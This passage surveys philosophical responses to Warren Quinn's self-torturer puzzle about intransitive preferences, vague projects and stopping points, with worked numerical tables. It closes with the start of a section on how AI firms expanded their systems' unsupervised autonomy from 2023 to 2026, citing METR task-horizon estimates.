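Tenenbaum and Raffman contrast the writer with someone who means to buy milk on the way home and will pass seven shops. He doesn't need to stop at any particular shop, but if he has passed six, he must stop at the seventh. The writer won't finish her book if she works too little, but there is never a moment when she must work or lose it. They call her minutes at the desk "general means" because she needs enough of them but no particular one.

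From this they derive a requirement and a set of permissions. The writer must do enough over the whole period to produce an acceptable book. At any given moment she may work on it, even if something else would be better for that moment alone. She needs these permissions because she could never meet the requirement if she always had to do what was best at the moment. But she doesn't have to use a permission at any particular time. The permissions don't allow her to keep typing while someone she loves is trapped in a burning building. They also don't cover writing a few pages on her deathbed with no hope of finishing, because that would not serve the project.

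So a course of action can be irrational even if no single act in it is. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this "top-down irrationality". They contrast it with the view of the decision theorist Paul Weirich, who recommends swimming the English Channel only if starting, continuing at each moment and finishing are each the best thing to do at the time. They see themselves as applying an old principle of rational choice, that a person with an end must take the means to it, to ends that take time, rather than adding a new one.

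### Stopping without a best place to stop

Tenenbaum and Raffman's self-torturer gets $100,000 for each turn and has two vague projects, which are to live relatively free of pain and to make enough money. By itself, the first project would permit her to refuse every offer. The second requires her to accept many of them, so she can use that permission only later in the series. She is rational if she stops at any point that leaves both projects in an acceptable state. Tenenbaum and Raffman therefore see nothing wrong with her planning to stop at turn 25 and stopping at turn 26.

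Someone may ask how the self-torturer can know when to stop if she has no plan and no best setting to aim for. Tenenbaum and Raffman compare her with a person who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing will never prevent him from finishing, but hours of it will. People in this position usually just stop with enough time left, without tossing a coin or fixing a moment in advance. Some psychological mechanism explains why a person stopped at 3:10 and not 3:11, but it doesn't justify choosing one over the other, and Tenenbaum and Raffman think no such justification is needed.

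This view also covers White's self-torturer who never makes a plan and reaches the highest setting. He aimed to avoid severe pain but failed to take the means to that end. White still finds this account, like the solutions based on plans, incomplete in important ways.

A weakness of the view is that it gives little guidance on how to trade one aim against another. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Harry, who wants as much money as possible and a life without pain. Once he learns about the dial, he should see that he can't have both, so he must revise at least one of these aims. But instrumental reasoning, which works out the means to a person's ends, may not settle which one. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept this and conclude that "rationality is not always purely calculative". A defender of orthodox theory will reply that the self-torturer's whole difficulty was deciding how much pain to accept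 for how much money, and that she has learned only that the amount should be acceptable.

### A single offer and a series of offers

Tenenbaum and Raffman set a condition that any solution should meet or explain away. A self-torturer who faces the whole series must stop before the last setting, but if she faces any one of its choices in isolation, she must, or at least may, turn the dial. They call this Non-Segmentation because it forbids treating a series as a string of separate choices.

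They support it with the case of Barry, who has chronic back pain. His pain happens to be as bad as it would be at the setting where he would have stopped had he worn Quinn's device. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection of a vitamin drug. It will make his back slightly worse, though he won't be able to feel the change. Many injections would leave him in agony, but the researchers want to give only one, and he can trust them. It seems he may take the money, and perhaps he would be foolish to refuse.

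In a companion case, an amnesiac self-torturer gets the same offers but forgets each one, so he doesn't know they form a series. He reasonably believes that an accident caused his pain, and he has no reason to expect another offer. He takes the money every time and ends in agony. He has been unlucky, but it is hard to call him irrational, whereas an ordinary self-torturer who ends at the same setting with the same money does seem irrational.

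Orthodox theory can't treat the single offer differently from the same offer in a series, because it ranks outcomes and Barry faces the same two outcomes as a self-torturer who has reached that level of pain. If she ought to refuse, so should he. Tenenbaum and Raffman can separate the cases because their view includes permissions. Refusing offers is a means to a pain-free life only for a person who expects many of them. Barry expects one, so his aim of avoiding pain gives him no special permission to refuse, and he should take the money. If scientists around his university were running similar experiments, he would be in a series and could refuse.

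### The smoker

Tenenbaum and Raffman object that Arntzenius and McCarthy's 1997 reply, which relies on records of the self-torturer's pain, works only if she is uncertain where another payment stops being worth the pain. Seeing the records would remove that uncertainty. Tenenbaum and Raffman think the puzzle would remain, because, like Carlson's revised version, it doesn't need imperceptible steps.

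Arntzenius and McCarthy had an answer to this version too. As she gets richer, each payment matters less to her, until even a slight increase in pain outweighs it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that she might want to give all the money back before she reaches that point, and that the experimenters could delay it by raising the payments. The first point fails against anyone who assigns each setting a utility, because her total utility can't fall below its starting value unless some turn has already lowered it. Larger payments would only postpone that turn, since on Tenenbaum and Raffman's own description no sum makes up for the highest settings.

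Their example of the smoker is a more serious challenge. Many people think that the pleasures of smoking, however often repeated, don't make up for disease and early death, yet they prefer to smoke the next cigarette because one cigarette hardly matters. Setting addiction aside, Tenenbaum and Raffman distinguish two ways smoking might do its damage, without claiming that either is good science. On the incremental hypothesis, every cigarette harms the lungs a little and the harm builds up. The smoker is then in much the same position as a person on the dial, and the 1997 reply may work. On the stochastic hypothesis, every cigarette has the same small chance of causing a fatal mutation, whatever the person has smoked before.

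Suppose each cigarette has a 0.1% chance of causing the disease. A smoker's chance of avoiding it after n cigarettes is 0.999ⁿ, so her chance of getting it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 9.5% after 100 cigarettes and 63% after 1,000. Yet the thousandth cigarette brings the same pleasure and the same 0.1% risk as the first, so past experience could not identify a point at which one more stops being worth the risk.

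According to Tenenbaum and Raffman, orthodox theory then allows only never smoking or always smoking. They assume that each cigarette gives the same pleasure, that the smoker's preferences don't change, and that she isn't exactly indifferent between the pleasure and the risk. They find this very hard to believe, because a person who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits for her health seems perfectly sensible. The same reasoning would allow a parent to skip a child's car seat on one short trip only if the parent would skip it on every similar trip.

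### Testing the smoker case

Whether the smoker is a counterexample depends on what her attitudes imply when expressed in numbers. Suppose each cigarette gives her 1 unit of utility, the disease takes away 500, and gains and losses simply add. The expected loss from the first cigarette is 0.001 × 500, or half a unit, so she should smoke it.

| Cigarettes | Chance of disease | Pleasure | Expected loss | Expected total |
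|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 100 | 47.6 | 52.4 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1,000 | 316.2 | 683.8 |

Each option in the series is still better than the one before, even once the disaster is more likely than not. The expected loss from a further cigarette shrinks, because the smoker may already have the disease, which she can get only once. So if the first cigarette is worth smoking, all of them are.

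If she counts the disease as worse, smoking the thousand cigarettes can stop being worth it, but so can smoking a single one. The first cigarette is worth smoking only if the harm of the disease is less than 1,000 units. Smoking all thousand is not worth it only if the harm is more than about 1,582 units, which is 1,000 divided by 0.632. No number meets both conditions, so a person who would accept any single cigarette but refuse the thousand can't be maximising expected utility with one fixed view of how bad the disease is.

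In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson proved a general result of this kind. He had offered some colleagues a coin-toss bet in which they could win $200 or lose $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets together. Samuelson showed that a person who maximises expected utility can't have both attitudes if he would turn down the single bet at every level of wealth the series might bring him to. Such a person would refuse the last bet however the others had gone, so he should refuse it in advance, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier bet, back to the first. The smoker has the opposite attitudes, accepting the single gamble but refusing the series. Samuelson remarks that when bets are favourable in utility, and not only in money, his theorem "goes nicely into reverse".

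He also warned against applying the result too broadly. Someone who refuses one toss now may reasonably accept a long series if he would accept the same toss once he was richer. Similarly, the smoker can maximise expected utility by smoking a few cigarettes and then stopping, if each cigarette gives less pleasure or carries more danger than the last. Tenenbaum and Raffman assume that neither happens. They are entitled to, but the assumption makes their smoker less like people who smoke occasionally.

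Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, calculates that the hundred tosses have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about one chance in 2,300 of losing any money. Some decision theorists reject Samuelson's conclusion because they find it so sensible to accept the hundred tosses and refuse the single one that they count the theorem against expected utility theory. Stefánsson rebuilds the argument from weaker premises. The crucial one is a principle he calls Event-Wise Dominance. By this principle, if the smoker would rather smoke another cigarette however the first 999 turn out, she must prefer 1,000 cigarettes to 999. She must likewise prefer 999 to 998, and so on down to one over none, so by transitivity she must prefer 1,000 to none. Stefánsson thinks that people who consider risk aversion rational have good reason to reject this principle.

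So Tenenbaum and Raffman can keep their sensible smoker only by giving up Event-Wise Dominance or transitivity. They say that some axioms of orthodox theory must be simplifications that leave out preferences like the self-torturer's, but decline to say which. Giving up Event-Wise Dominance is a real loss, because their smoker can then know that she will want the next cigarette whatever has happened so far, and still rank smoking it below not smoking it when she considers the whole series.

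Defenders of orthodox theory have to give up the judgement that smoking a few cigarettes and then quitting for health reasons can be the best course under the stated assumptions. They can soften this by saying that the light smoker errs only slightly. Suppose she counts the disease as a loss of 5,000 units. Every cigarette is then a mistake, but ten leave her only about 40 units worse off than none, while a thousand leave her about 2,160 worse off. On this view, the error is easy to make because people treat a one-in-a-thousand chance as zero. This seems to me the more natural account of most real cases, but it is harder to apply to someone who has thought carefully about the odds, still wants the occasional cigarette and refuses a lifetime of them.

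### Elson's reply: a borderline zone around the best setting

Tenenbaum and Raffman had denied that the self-torturer's puzzle is just the paradox of the heap, because the self-torturer has to weigh pain against money at every step. Elson answers that this can't support their general claim about vague projects, since many such projects involve no weighing of that kind. A writer really is trying to find where the non-books end and the books begin, and Tuck's shepherd is trying to find the same kind of boundary for his pile of stones.

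Elson shows what vagueness contributes to the shepherd's trouble by describing a case without it. A shepherd called John has ten hours of daylight to build a cairn, which consists of exactly 15 stones and is worth 200 units of utility to him. Each stone takes half an hour to move, and he loses 4 units by missing an episode of his favourite television programme. John should watch television for two and a half hours and then start work, for a gain of 200 − 60 = 140 units. He reaches this answer by maximising utility at each half-hour, because waiting is better every time except at the last moment when he can still finish. The vague case differs only in that nobody can say which moment that is. In the vague case, the claim that waiting is always better is a tolerance principle, and so false.

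Elson next argues that a comparison can be vague in the same way. He separates binary desires, which a situation either satisfies or doesn't, from essentially comparative ones, which are for more or less of something. The shepherd's wish for a cairn is binary, so once it is too late to build one, he may as well watch television. The self-torturer's wish for less pain is comparative. Even if she has already gone too far, the next turn will increase her pain, so she still has good reason not to take it.

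In Elson's precise model of her case, the utility of the money is 5 times the number of the setting, and the pain grows by a factor of about 1.33 from each setting to the next. Subtracting the pain from the money gives these figures:

| Setting | Money | Pain | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
| 9 | 45 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| 15 | 75 | 73.1 | 1.9 |
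| 16 | 80 | 97.3 | −17.3 |

She should stop at 10. The turn from 9 to 10 adds 4.3 units of pain for 5 units of money, and the turn from 10 to 11 adds 5.8 units of pain for the same 5. By setting 16 she is worse off than when she began. The formula wrongly gives her one unit of pain when the device is off, but subtracting that unit at every setting would not change the best stopping point.

Real people don't have such exact utilities, so Elson supposes that it is vague where the peak lies. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it is unsettled whether each payment is worth 3 units to her, 8 units, or something in between. At 3 units the best setting is setting 8, and at 8 units it is setting 12. However the value is settled, she should go on if she is below setting 8, and she has gone too far if she is above setting 12. From setting 8 to setting 12, each setting might be the best, and none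 is definitely better than the others.

Elson advises her to stop somewhere in this borderline zone. On the epistemic view of vagueness, she is ignorant of her own exact preferences and must act under uncertainty. Indeterminists hold that no fact settles whether stopping in the zone maximises her utility, but that stopping outside it definitely does not. Elson thinks she should therefore stop in the zone, though he doesn't think an option that might be best, with no fact settling the matter, always beats one that definitely isn't. If one option would make it indeterminate whether she got 100 units or 10, and another would definitely give her 80, she should take the 80. Within the zone she can pick any setting, just as a donkey between two equal bales of hay needs only to choose one.

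Elson's advice is close in practice to Tenenbaum and Raffman's. Both accounts allow the self-torturer to stop at any of several settings, without a plan. The accounts differ on why a further turn tempts her. Tenenbaum and Raffman hold that each turn really is better when she considers it by itself. Elson holds that at least one turn is not, and that she is tempted to continue because she can't tell which one.

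The two views disagree about Barry's case. If his pain already matches a setting well beyond the zone, Elson's argument implies that he should refuse a single payment for a single small increase. This is easy to accept in the model because late turns are not small: the turn from 15 to 16 adds more pain than the self-torturer feels at setting 11. On a longer dial with smaller steps, Elson would reach the same awkward verdict as Voorhoeve and Binmore, and would have to explain why the strong impression that Barry may take the money is mistaken.

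Elson concedes that his account doesn't cover steps that are truly imperceptible. He assumes from the start that each setting hurts slightly more than the last. He writes that pain is bad only because of how it feels, so if a turn doesn't change how the self-torturer feels, it is hard to see what could justify refusing the money. He adds that Tenenbaum and Raffman also move to perceptible steps, that this weakens the puzzle considerably, and that nobody has fully explained the original version. Carlson's proof that some settings must differ detectably isn't enough for Elson's account, because the difference must also be large enough to outweigh $10,000.

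### Whether people have vague aims at all

Chappell sided with Elson in 2016 but questioned something Elson had granted. In *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer*, he supposes that a life is no longer clearly "relatively pain-free" after about 20 increases in pain, and is clearly not after 25. If the self-torturer cares about having a relatively pain-free life, she should mind going from 19 to 25 more than going from 0 to 19, though the first change adds 6 units of pain and the second adds 19. Chappell finds this absurd, arguing that people care about the pain, not about whether a phrase still applies to it.

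Chappell extended the argument in *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016). Some goals come in degrees. A writer wants a better book and wants to spend less time on it, and someone who wants a restful night would rather have a more restful one. Other goals are either met or not. The shepherd needs a pile that he will notice in the hills, and a given pile will either serve or not. Chappell allows that whims may be an exception. If a child wishes to be inside a cloud, it may be vague whether the aeroplane was ever fully inside one. In *Self-Torturers without Diminishing Marginal Value* (2016), he also replaced the money with a brief burst of euphoria for each permanent increase in pain, so that the diminishing marginal value of money could not explain the puzzle.

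Chappell's point about pain is persuasive, since people don't care where the boundaries of a phrase lie, but it weakens Tenenbaum and Raffman's book example less than it seems to. He accepts that the quality of a book and the time spent on it may not be exactly comparable. A writer who can't compare them exactly still has many acceptable places to stop and no best one, even if neither of her aims is vague.

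Tenenbaum defended and expanded the theory in a book, *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), and in a summary for a philosophy blog, *Rational Powers in Action III*. In the summary, he gives the example of baking a cake while listening to the radio. He always prefers to listen for one more millisecond, and there is no exact last moment at which he can return to baking and still produce an acceptable cake. He infers that a person's rationality over time doesn't depend only on her rationality at each moment. He also thinks that aiming for enough is a rational ideal in its own right, not a concession to limited brainpower, because aims like these have no maximum.

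In a footnote, Tenenbaum answers readers who suspect him of exploiting vague words. He says that repeated gambles can produce a very similar structure, and the smoker faces gambles of this kind. Elson's borderline zone does not help her, because it depends on a peak somewhere in the middle of the series. If the risk is constant and the pleasure never fades, the best number of cigarettes is either none or all of them. This holds however bad the disease is, so it also holds if the badness of the disease is vague. A smoker who stops after ten has therefore definitely failed to maximise expected utility, and someone who still thinks her reasonable can't blame the disagreement on a paradox of the heap.

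## 2010 to the present: judging outcomes as terrible or acceptable instead of in pairs

Quinn and most of his critics assumed that the self-torturer makes a mistake if he turns the dial to 1,000. Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University, denied this. In *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010), he argued that it is not irrational to have intransitive preferences or to choose in line with them. Chrisoula Andreou, who had defended a plan solution in 2006, rejected his reasoning but took the challenge seriously. She came to think that preferences between pairs of settings can't alone explain what is wrong with ending at 1,000, and that the explanation also needs categorical appraisals, which are judgements of a single outcome by itself, such as "great" or "terrible".

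### MacIntosh's challenge

Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, quotes MacIntosh's claim that a self-torturer who really has intransitive preferences "rationally should proceed to the maximum level". At any lower setting he prefers the next one, so by his own preferences he does worse by staying, and moving up does not leave him worse off than before.

MacIntosh did not think that real people should choose agony. He thought the story makes sense only if the man's preferences are transitive and his best stopping point is definite. If such a man goes too far, he shows ordinary weakness of will. If the best stopping point is vague, a rational person will break the tie arbitrarily, perhaps by tossing a coin. Andreou had used the self-torturer as a model of procrastination, in which a person prefers each small indulgence to getting on with her work and ends up missing her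 goal. MacIntosh thought weakness of will explained procrastination too.

MacIntosh compares each setting only with the one before it. A man at 1,000 is no worse off than he was at 999, but by his own preferences he is much worse off than at 0, where he could have stayed. MacIntosh can answer that every setting has this defect, since the man could always have had another that he prefers. Anyone who thinks going to the top is irrational therefore has to find something wrong with 1,000 that isn't also wrong with a sensible stopping point such as 300.

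### Andreou's objection to Quinn

Andreou argues that Quinn can't find it, because his reasoning undermines itself:

1. Quinn objects to ending at 1,000 because it serves the man's preferences worse than 0, which was available.
2. He advises the man to plan to stop at, say, 300, and says that rationality requires him to keep to the plan.
3. But 300 serves the man's preferences worse than 301, which is also available.
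4. So rationality sometimes requires a person to accept an option that serves his preferences worse than another, and Quinn can't condemn 1,000 merely for being such an option.

She illustrates the difficulty with five cups of tea. Suppose a woman prefers each cup to the one before it, yet also prefers the first to the fifth. Whichever cup she drinks, she could have had one she preferred. But if all five are good, nothing has gone wrong when she ends up with the fifth. Her preferences form the same kind of loop as the self-torturer's, so the loop alone can't explain why his outcome is terrible and hers is acceptable.

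Quinn might reply that 0 is special because the man started there. Andreou finds this ad hoc. Once Quinn lets the man settle for less than he could have had, Quinn needs a reason to treat the starting point differently from any other option. Quinn also can't say that 1,000 is far lower than 0 in the man's ranking, because the ranking is a loop, with no top or bottom to measure from.

Another reply is that some preferences are stronger than others. The man would pay up to $10,000 to have setting 301 instead of 300, but $10,000,000 to get from 1,000 back to 0. This separates the two cases and seems to be Quinn's best available answer. It also requires knowing more than which setting the man prefers in each pair, so it supports Andreou's claim that those preferences alone are not enough.

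She also doubts that Quinn can appeal to his belief that "better than" is transitive. If "better" means better at serving the man's preferences, then "better than" should form a loop whenever those preferences do. If it means something else, Quinn must explain why it matters, since he holds that rationality only serves a person's preferences.

Some philosophers might accept that every setting is an irrational choice for the self-torturer. Andreou thinks Temkin is more open to such dilemmas than Quinn was. She follows Quinn in assuming that the self-torturer can choose rationally.

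### Two ways of judging an option

Andreou takes her solution from the philosophy of perception. The philosopher David Papineau distinguishes two responses to colour. Someone who sees two similar patches of paint side by side may notice that one is slightly redder, which is a relational response. Someone who sees one patch alone sees it as red, which is a categorical response. People can tell apart far more shades side by side than they can recognise one at a time.

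Andreou cites a 1994 paper in which Raffman argued that two patches may seem to belong to different categories when a person judges them singly, but to the same category when she judges them as a pair. Raffman used this to explain how the two ends of a smooth series can differ in kind.

A preference is a relational response, because it compares two options. The self-torturer also has categorical responses, in which he judges an option on its own. He thinks that living at setting 300 with $3,000,000 would be great and that living at setting 1,000 would be terrible. Both kinds of response are his, so we can use both and still judge him by what he cares about. In *Instrumental Rationality Revamped*, a chapter of her book *Choosing Well*, Andreou (2023) argues that philosophers have been wrong to assess rationality by relational responses alone.

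Under her principle, a person's choices over time should not leave him with an option in a lower category than another he could have had, unless something unexpected happens. It applies only if his categories have a clear order, which they would not if, for example, he ranked "great" above "good", "good" above "poor" and "poor" above "great".

An example with invented boundaries shows how the principle applies to the dial. Suppose the self-torturer would definitely call every setting from 100 to 350 great and every setting above 450 less than great. Whether the settings between 350 and 450 are great is unsettled, and those from 800 upwards are definitely terrible. No single step takes him from one definite category to another. The step from 350 to 351, for example, takes him from a definitely great setting to one that may still be great. The principle therefore never forbids a single turn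 considered alone, but it does forbid the whole series of turns from 0 to 1,000, because he could have stopped at a great setting and ended at a terrible one.

The principle lets the self-torturer stop at 300 although he prefers 301. He may also change his mind at 300, go on to 301 and stop there, since both settings are definitely great. In a single choice between 999 and 1,000, he may take the extra $10,000, because both are terrible and no better setting is available. His weekly offers are different because great settings are still available when he starts.

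According to the University of Utah's page about *Choosing Well*, Andreou thinks that following the advice not to sweat the small stuff can lead to disaster, because big things are made of small ones.

### Choosing Well and its critics

In *Choosing Well* (2023), Andreou extended the argument to other irregular preferences. Adler (2025), reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, contrasts it with a "classical model" on which preferences are rational if and only if they are complete and transitive. Andreou denies that rational preferences have to be transitive.

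Categories can't explain everything that goes wrong with cyclic preferences. The candidate who paid the dean three $20 bribes ended with the contract he started with and $60 less. If all the contracts are good, he is still in the same category, yet he has been foolish. Andreou adds a second principle, which prohibits ending with an option that is identical to another except that it is worse in a single respect. This rules out ending with the original contract minus $60.

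Johanna Thoma, a philosopher at the University of Bayreuth, accepts in *Preferences* (2024) that rationality can apply to a whole series of choices, but doubts that Andreou needs categories as well. She points out that some ways of choosing from a loop use only preferences. One comes from Nicholas Miller's 1980 work on voting. An option X is "covered" if the person prefers some other option Y to X, and also prefers Y to every option that she prefers X to. The rule is never to choose a covered option. At least one option is always uncovered, so the rule always permits some choice.

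The short dial described earlier, which runs from 0 to 10, illustrates the rule. The woman wearing it prefers the higher of two settings when they are at most three steps apart, but not when they are four or more apart.

| Setting | Settings she ranks below it | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 10 | No |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 and 7 to 10 | No |
| 6 | 3, 4, 5 and 10 | No |
| 7 | 4, 5, 6 | Yes, by 0 |
| 10 | 7, 8, 9 | Yes, by 0 |

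She prefers setting 0 to setting 10. She prefers setting 10 only to settings 7, 8 and 9, and she prefers setting 0 to those as well. So setting 0 covers setting 10, and the rule forbids going to the top. It also forbids settings 7, 8 and 9, but allows settings 0 to 6. This supports Thoma against Andreou's claim that, without categories, nothing could show that going to the top is irrational.

But the rule allows the woman to stop at 6, although she would rather be at 0, or to refuse to start. Thoma expects that, if a person's preferences and categories fit together, the uncovered options will be in her highest category. On this dial, the woman would then rate 0 and 6 as highly as 3. If she instead thinks that 3 is great and 0 and 6 are only fairly good, Andreou's principle gives her guidance that the rule doesn't.

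Thoma objects more generally that people facing a difficult choice start from the features of the options they care about, in this case having less pain and more money, and only then work towards a preference or a verdict such as "great". They can make mistakes on the way. Someone might put one job in a higher category than another, even though the second is better in one respect and worse in none, and it would be silly to insist that she act on that judgement. Thoma concludes that both preferences and categories are fallible summaries of what a person cares about. This seems right about how people deliberate, but the self-torturer still has to decide how much pain to accept for how much money.

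Tenenbaum had also concluded that rational choice theory relies too heavily on preferences. His *Rational Powers in Action* (2020) starts with the ends that people pursue over time. At a symposium on the book, Andreou (2023) agreed with his general concerns about the standard picture, which focuses on choices of momentary acts, but they disagree about what to add to it. Tenenbaum thinks no principle about categories is needed, because the self-torturer fails by not taking the means to a pain-free life. In *The Categorial and the Relational in Rational Choice* (2024), he examined whether categories can do what Andreou wants in cases where preferences follow the self-torturer's pattern.

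### Whether one best setting lies behind the categories

In *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (2024), Mark Budolfson, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, speaks for readers who still find orthodox theory attractive. He compares the dial with a textbook problem in environmental economics. A little pollution brings a society more benefit than harm, but each extra unit brings less net benefit than the last. The best amount of pollution is the point where extra units start to do more harm than good. Orthodox theorists can say that the dial has a best setting for the same reason, as Elson had argued.

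This would also explain the categories. The great settings would be those near the peak, and the terrible ones those far beyond it. Categories would then only roughly describe a complete ranking, whereas Andreou thinks they are a separate source of reasons.

Budolfson then gives Andreou a possible answer. Suppose that the wearer, like Barry with his back pain, gets a single offer but knows he is already at the best setting. Taking the $10,000 can still seem reasonable, although it would make his life slightly worse overall. Someone could then agree that there is a best setting and still say that it is always rational to prefer the next one. Budolfson suggests a principle that would support this preference, namely that it is rational to prefer an option that is significantly better than another in some respect and not significantly worse in any. He expects critics to object that this is the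 principle that leads people into disaster by small steps.

Andreou also holds that rationality advises against choosing an option when a better one is available. If 300 is the best setting, rationality advises the man against taking 301. This is in tension with her view that he can still rationally prefer 301, though she argues in the book that the two claims are compatible. Anyone who accepts both must allow that a person can rationally prefer an option that rationality advises against choosing. Orthodox theorists will find that odd, because they think a person's preferences determine what she should choose.

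### Portmore on why the better step may be wrong

Portmore wants to solve the puzzle without categories and without changing any of Quinn's assumptions. He grants that the next setting is always better by the man's preferences, but denies that the man ought always to move to it, because an act can be the best available and still not be what a person ought to do.

Suppose, for example, that taking a daily multivitamin makes people live longer, and that believing this would be useful. But a person has only seen studies that find a correlation, and could form the belief only by confusing correlation with cause. Portmore thinks she has no obligation to form it. Obligations apply to people because they can respond properly to reasons, so it would make no sense to require something they can do only by responding badly to reasons.

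Portmore then imagines a wearer called Quintin, who has resolved to stop at 50 and has reached it. He could get to 51 either by knocking the dial accidentally, in which case he would not be in control of what he did, or by reconsidering his decision and turning the dial deliberately. He made the resolution to protect himself against this temptation, so Portmore, following the philosopher Richard Holton, says Quintin has decisive reason not to reconsider unless something relevant has changed. Quintin therefore can't deliberately go on to 51 without responding badly to his reasons.

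Portmore also answers White's case of the man who never makes a plan. He says that a wearer who would otherwise risk going too far must choose a setting he prefers to both 0 and 1,000 and resolve to stop there. A man who drifts up to 1,000 has broken this requirement, but one who would have stopped in time anyway has not, because he didn't need a resolution.

The main difficulty with Portmore's view is its ban on reconsidering, which he accepts mainly because he finds it intuitive. Tenenbaum and Raffman had already rejected that intuition with their example of the woman who planned to stop at 25 and stopped at 26. Portmore also accepts an odd consequence of his view. If a pill would make Quintin turn the dial to 51, Quintin should take it, although he should not turn the dial there of his own accord. If someone offered him a new pill every week, he would need another resolution to protect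 him from the pills.

Portmore's test for a stopping point is also permissive, since it admits any setting that the man prefers to both 0 and 1,000. A setting with a good deal of pain may pass if the money just makes up for it. Portmore takes no position on whether there is a non-arbitrary way to choose among the settings that pass.

### White's plan without a plan

On White's view, the self-torturer should "choose as if he'd had a plan all along", even if he never made one. He may turn the dial only if that turn could have been a step in a plan that would have been reasonable to adopt at the start. White uses Carlson's rule to identify such plans. If the rule selects a plan to stop at 300, a man who went to the top without a plan made his mistake when he first moved to 301.

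This requires the man to consider options he no longer has. Even if he cannot return to 120, his preference for it over 301 still counts against moving to 301. People usually call it a mistake to let past losses influence a present decision. White replies with an example. Someone has promised to buy milk on the way home and would have an excuse if the shop closed early. If he goes for a beer first and misses the closing time, he should walk to a more distant shop. He did nothing wrong by having the beer, but he has to be able to defend everything he did that evening, and he could not reasonably have planned to have the beer and go home without the milk. In the same way, White says, the self-torturer has to answer for going from 0 to 301, not just from 300 to 301.

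The example is persuasive about promises, but a promise gives another person a claim to the milk, and nobody has a claim on the self-torturer. In a related objection, Portmore imagines a man at 900 who doesn't care whether going to 901 could have been part of a reasonable plan. If rationality only serves his preferences, it is hard to see why he should care.

It is also unclear how White's rule applies to someone who has already broken it. He concedes that it may be impossible to say whether a plan to go to 998 would have been more or less unreasonable than a plan to go to 999, in which case the original plans no longer matter. He leaves open whether the rule might apply again from some later time. Restarting it could be dangerous on the short dial. Starting from 0, the woman should go no further than 3. If she slips to 4 and the rule restarts there, she may go on to 7. If she then slips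 to 8 and it restarts again, she may go to the top.

### What the solutions tell the wearer to do

The solutions give different advice to someone who is actually wearing the device.

| Solution | Where to stop | Does the wearer need a plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Voorhoeve and Binmore | The best setting, which he finds by comparing settings far apart | No |
| Quinn | The setting he chose in advance | Yes |
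| Portmore | A setting he prefers to both 0 and 1,000 | Only if he would otherwise risk going too far |
| White | No higher than the last setting he prefers to every lower one | No |
| Elson | Any setting in the borderline zone around the best one | No |
| Tenenbaum and Raffman | Any setting that leaves him with enough money and little enough pain | No |
| Andreou | Any setting that is not definitely in a lower category than another he could have had | No |
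| Budolfson | The first setting at which he can tell that he has passed the best one | No |

Andreou advises the self-torturer not to settle for a setting that is definitely only acceptable when great ones are available, which is stricter than advising him to avoid terrible settings. But for someone whose only categories are "terrible" and "not terrible", her advice rules out only the terrible settings. The size of the permitted range therefore depends on how finely a person sorts outcomes.

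Budolfson doubts that any of the other advice is usable. The man can feel every setting during the trial periods, but he can't learn from them what it is like to live with the pain for years, or how much he would enjoy the money while in pain. He can't know at the start that 300 is near the best setting, and he may not know it when he gets there. Budolfson therefore tells him to keep going until he can tell that he has passed the best setting, and then stop. Budolfson also objects that Andreou's principle allows the man to stop as soon as he reaches the great settings, before he has enough evidence that they are great.

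Budolfson's advice is good if the man notices his mistake quickly. In the earlier invented example, the best total was 2,495 units at setting 500. If he notices when a turn leaves him 1 unit worse off, he will stop at 550 and lose only about 25 units. If he notices only when a turn leaves him 5 units worse off, he will stop at 750 and lose a quarter of what he had gained. He can't turn the dial back, so the advice is worst for people who are slow to notice gradual changes.

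The theories also differ over a man who has already gone much too far and is at, say, 850. On Elson's view each further turn does him more harm than good, so he should stop at once. Portmore agrees that he should not go on, because he failed to make a resolution when he needed one. On Andreou's principle, if every setting from 850 to 1,000 is terrible, all the settings he can still reach are in the same category, so he may go on to the top. She could avoid this by dividing the terrible settings into bad and worse. But if she divides them finely enough, neighbouring settings will fall into different categories, and the man will sometimes prefer the next setting even though he puts it in a worse category.

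## 2023 to 2026: how AI firms gave their systems more to do unsupervised

A firm that gradually lets AI systems work with less supervision has no single measure to track, because three things can change separately: what the systems can do, how much of the firm's work people give them, and how much they may do without a person approving or checking it. Only the last is AI autonomy. A system that writes most of a firm's code may still need a person's approval for each change, and a very capable system may have almost no permissions.

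The fullest public records come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, American firms that build large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write prose and computer code. OpenAI's best-known product is ChatGPT, and Anthropic's is Claude. The firms themselves report most of the figures on how they use AI in their own work, and each firm chooses what to count.

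### What the systems could do

In 2023 most users of language models typed questions into a chatbot and got back text that they could copy or ignore. Firms have since turned the models into agents, programs that work through a task in many steps by running commands, editing files and browsing the web.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures ability by the longest task a system completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. Its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was about three and a half minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 paper, gives METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. Anthropic also describes a test in which a system gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Systems succeeded about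 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

These test results don't settle how much freedom a system should have. A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, and METR's measure doesn't show what the model does when it fails.

### How much work the firms handed over

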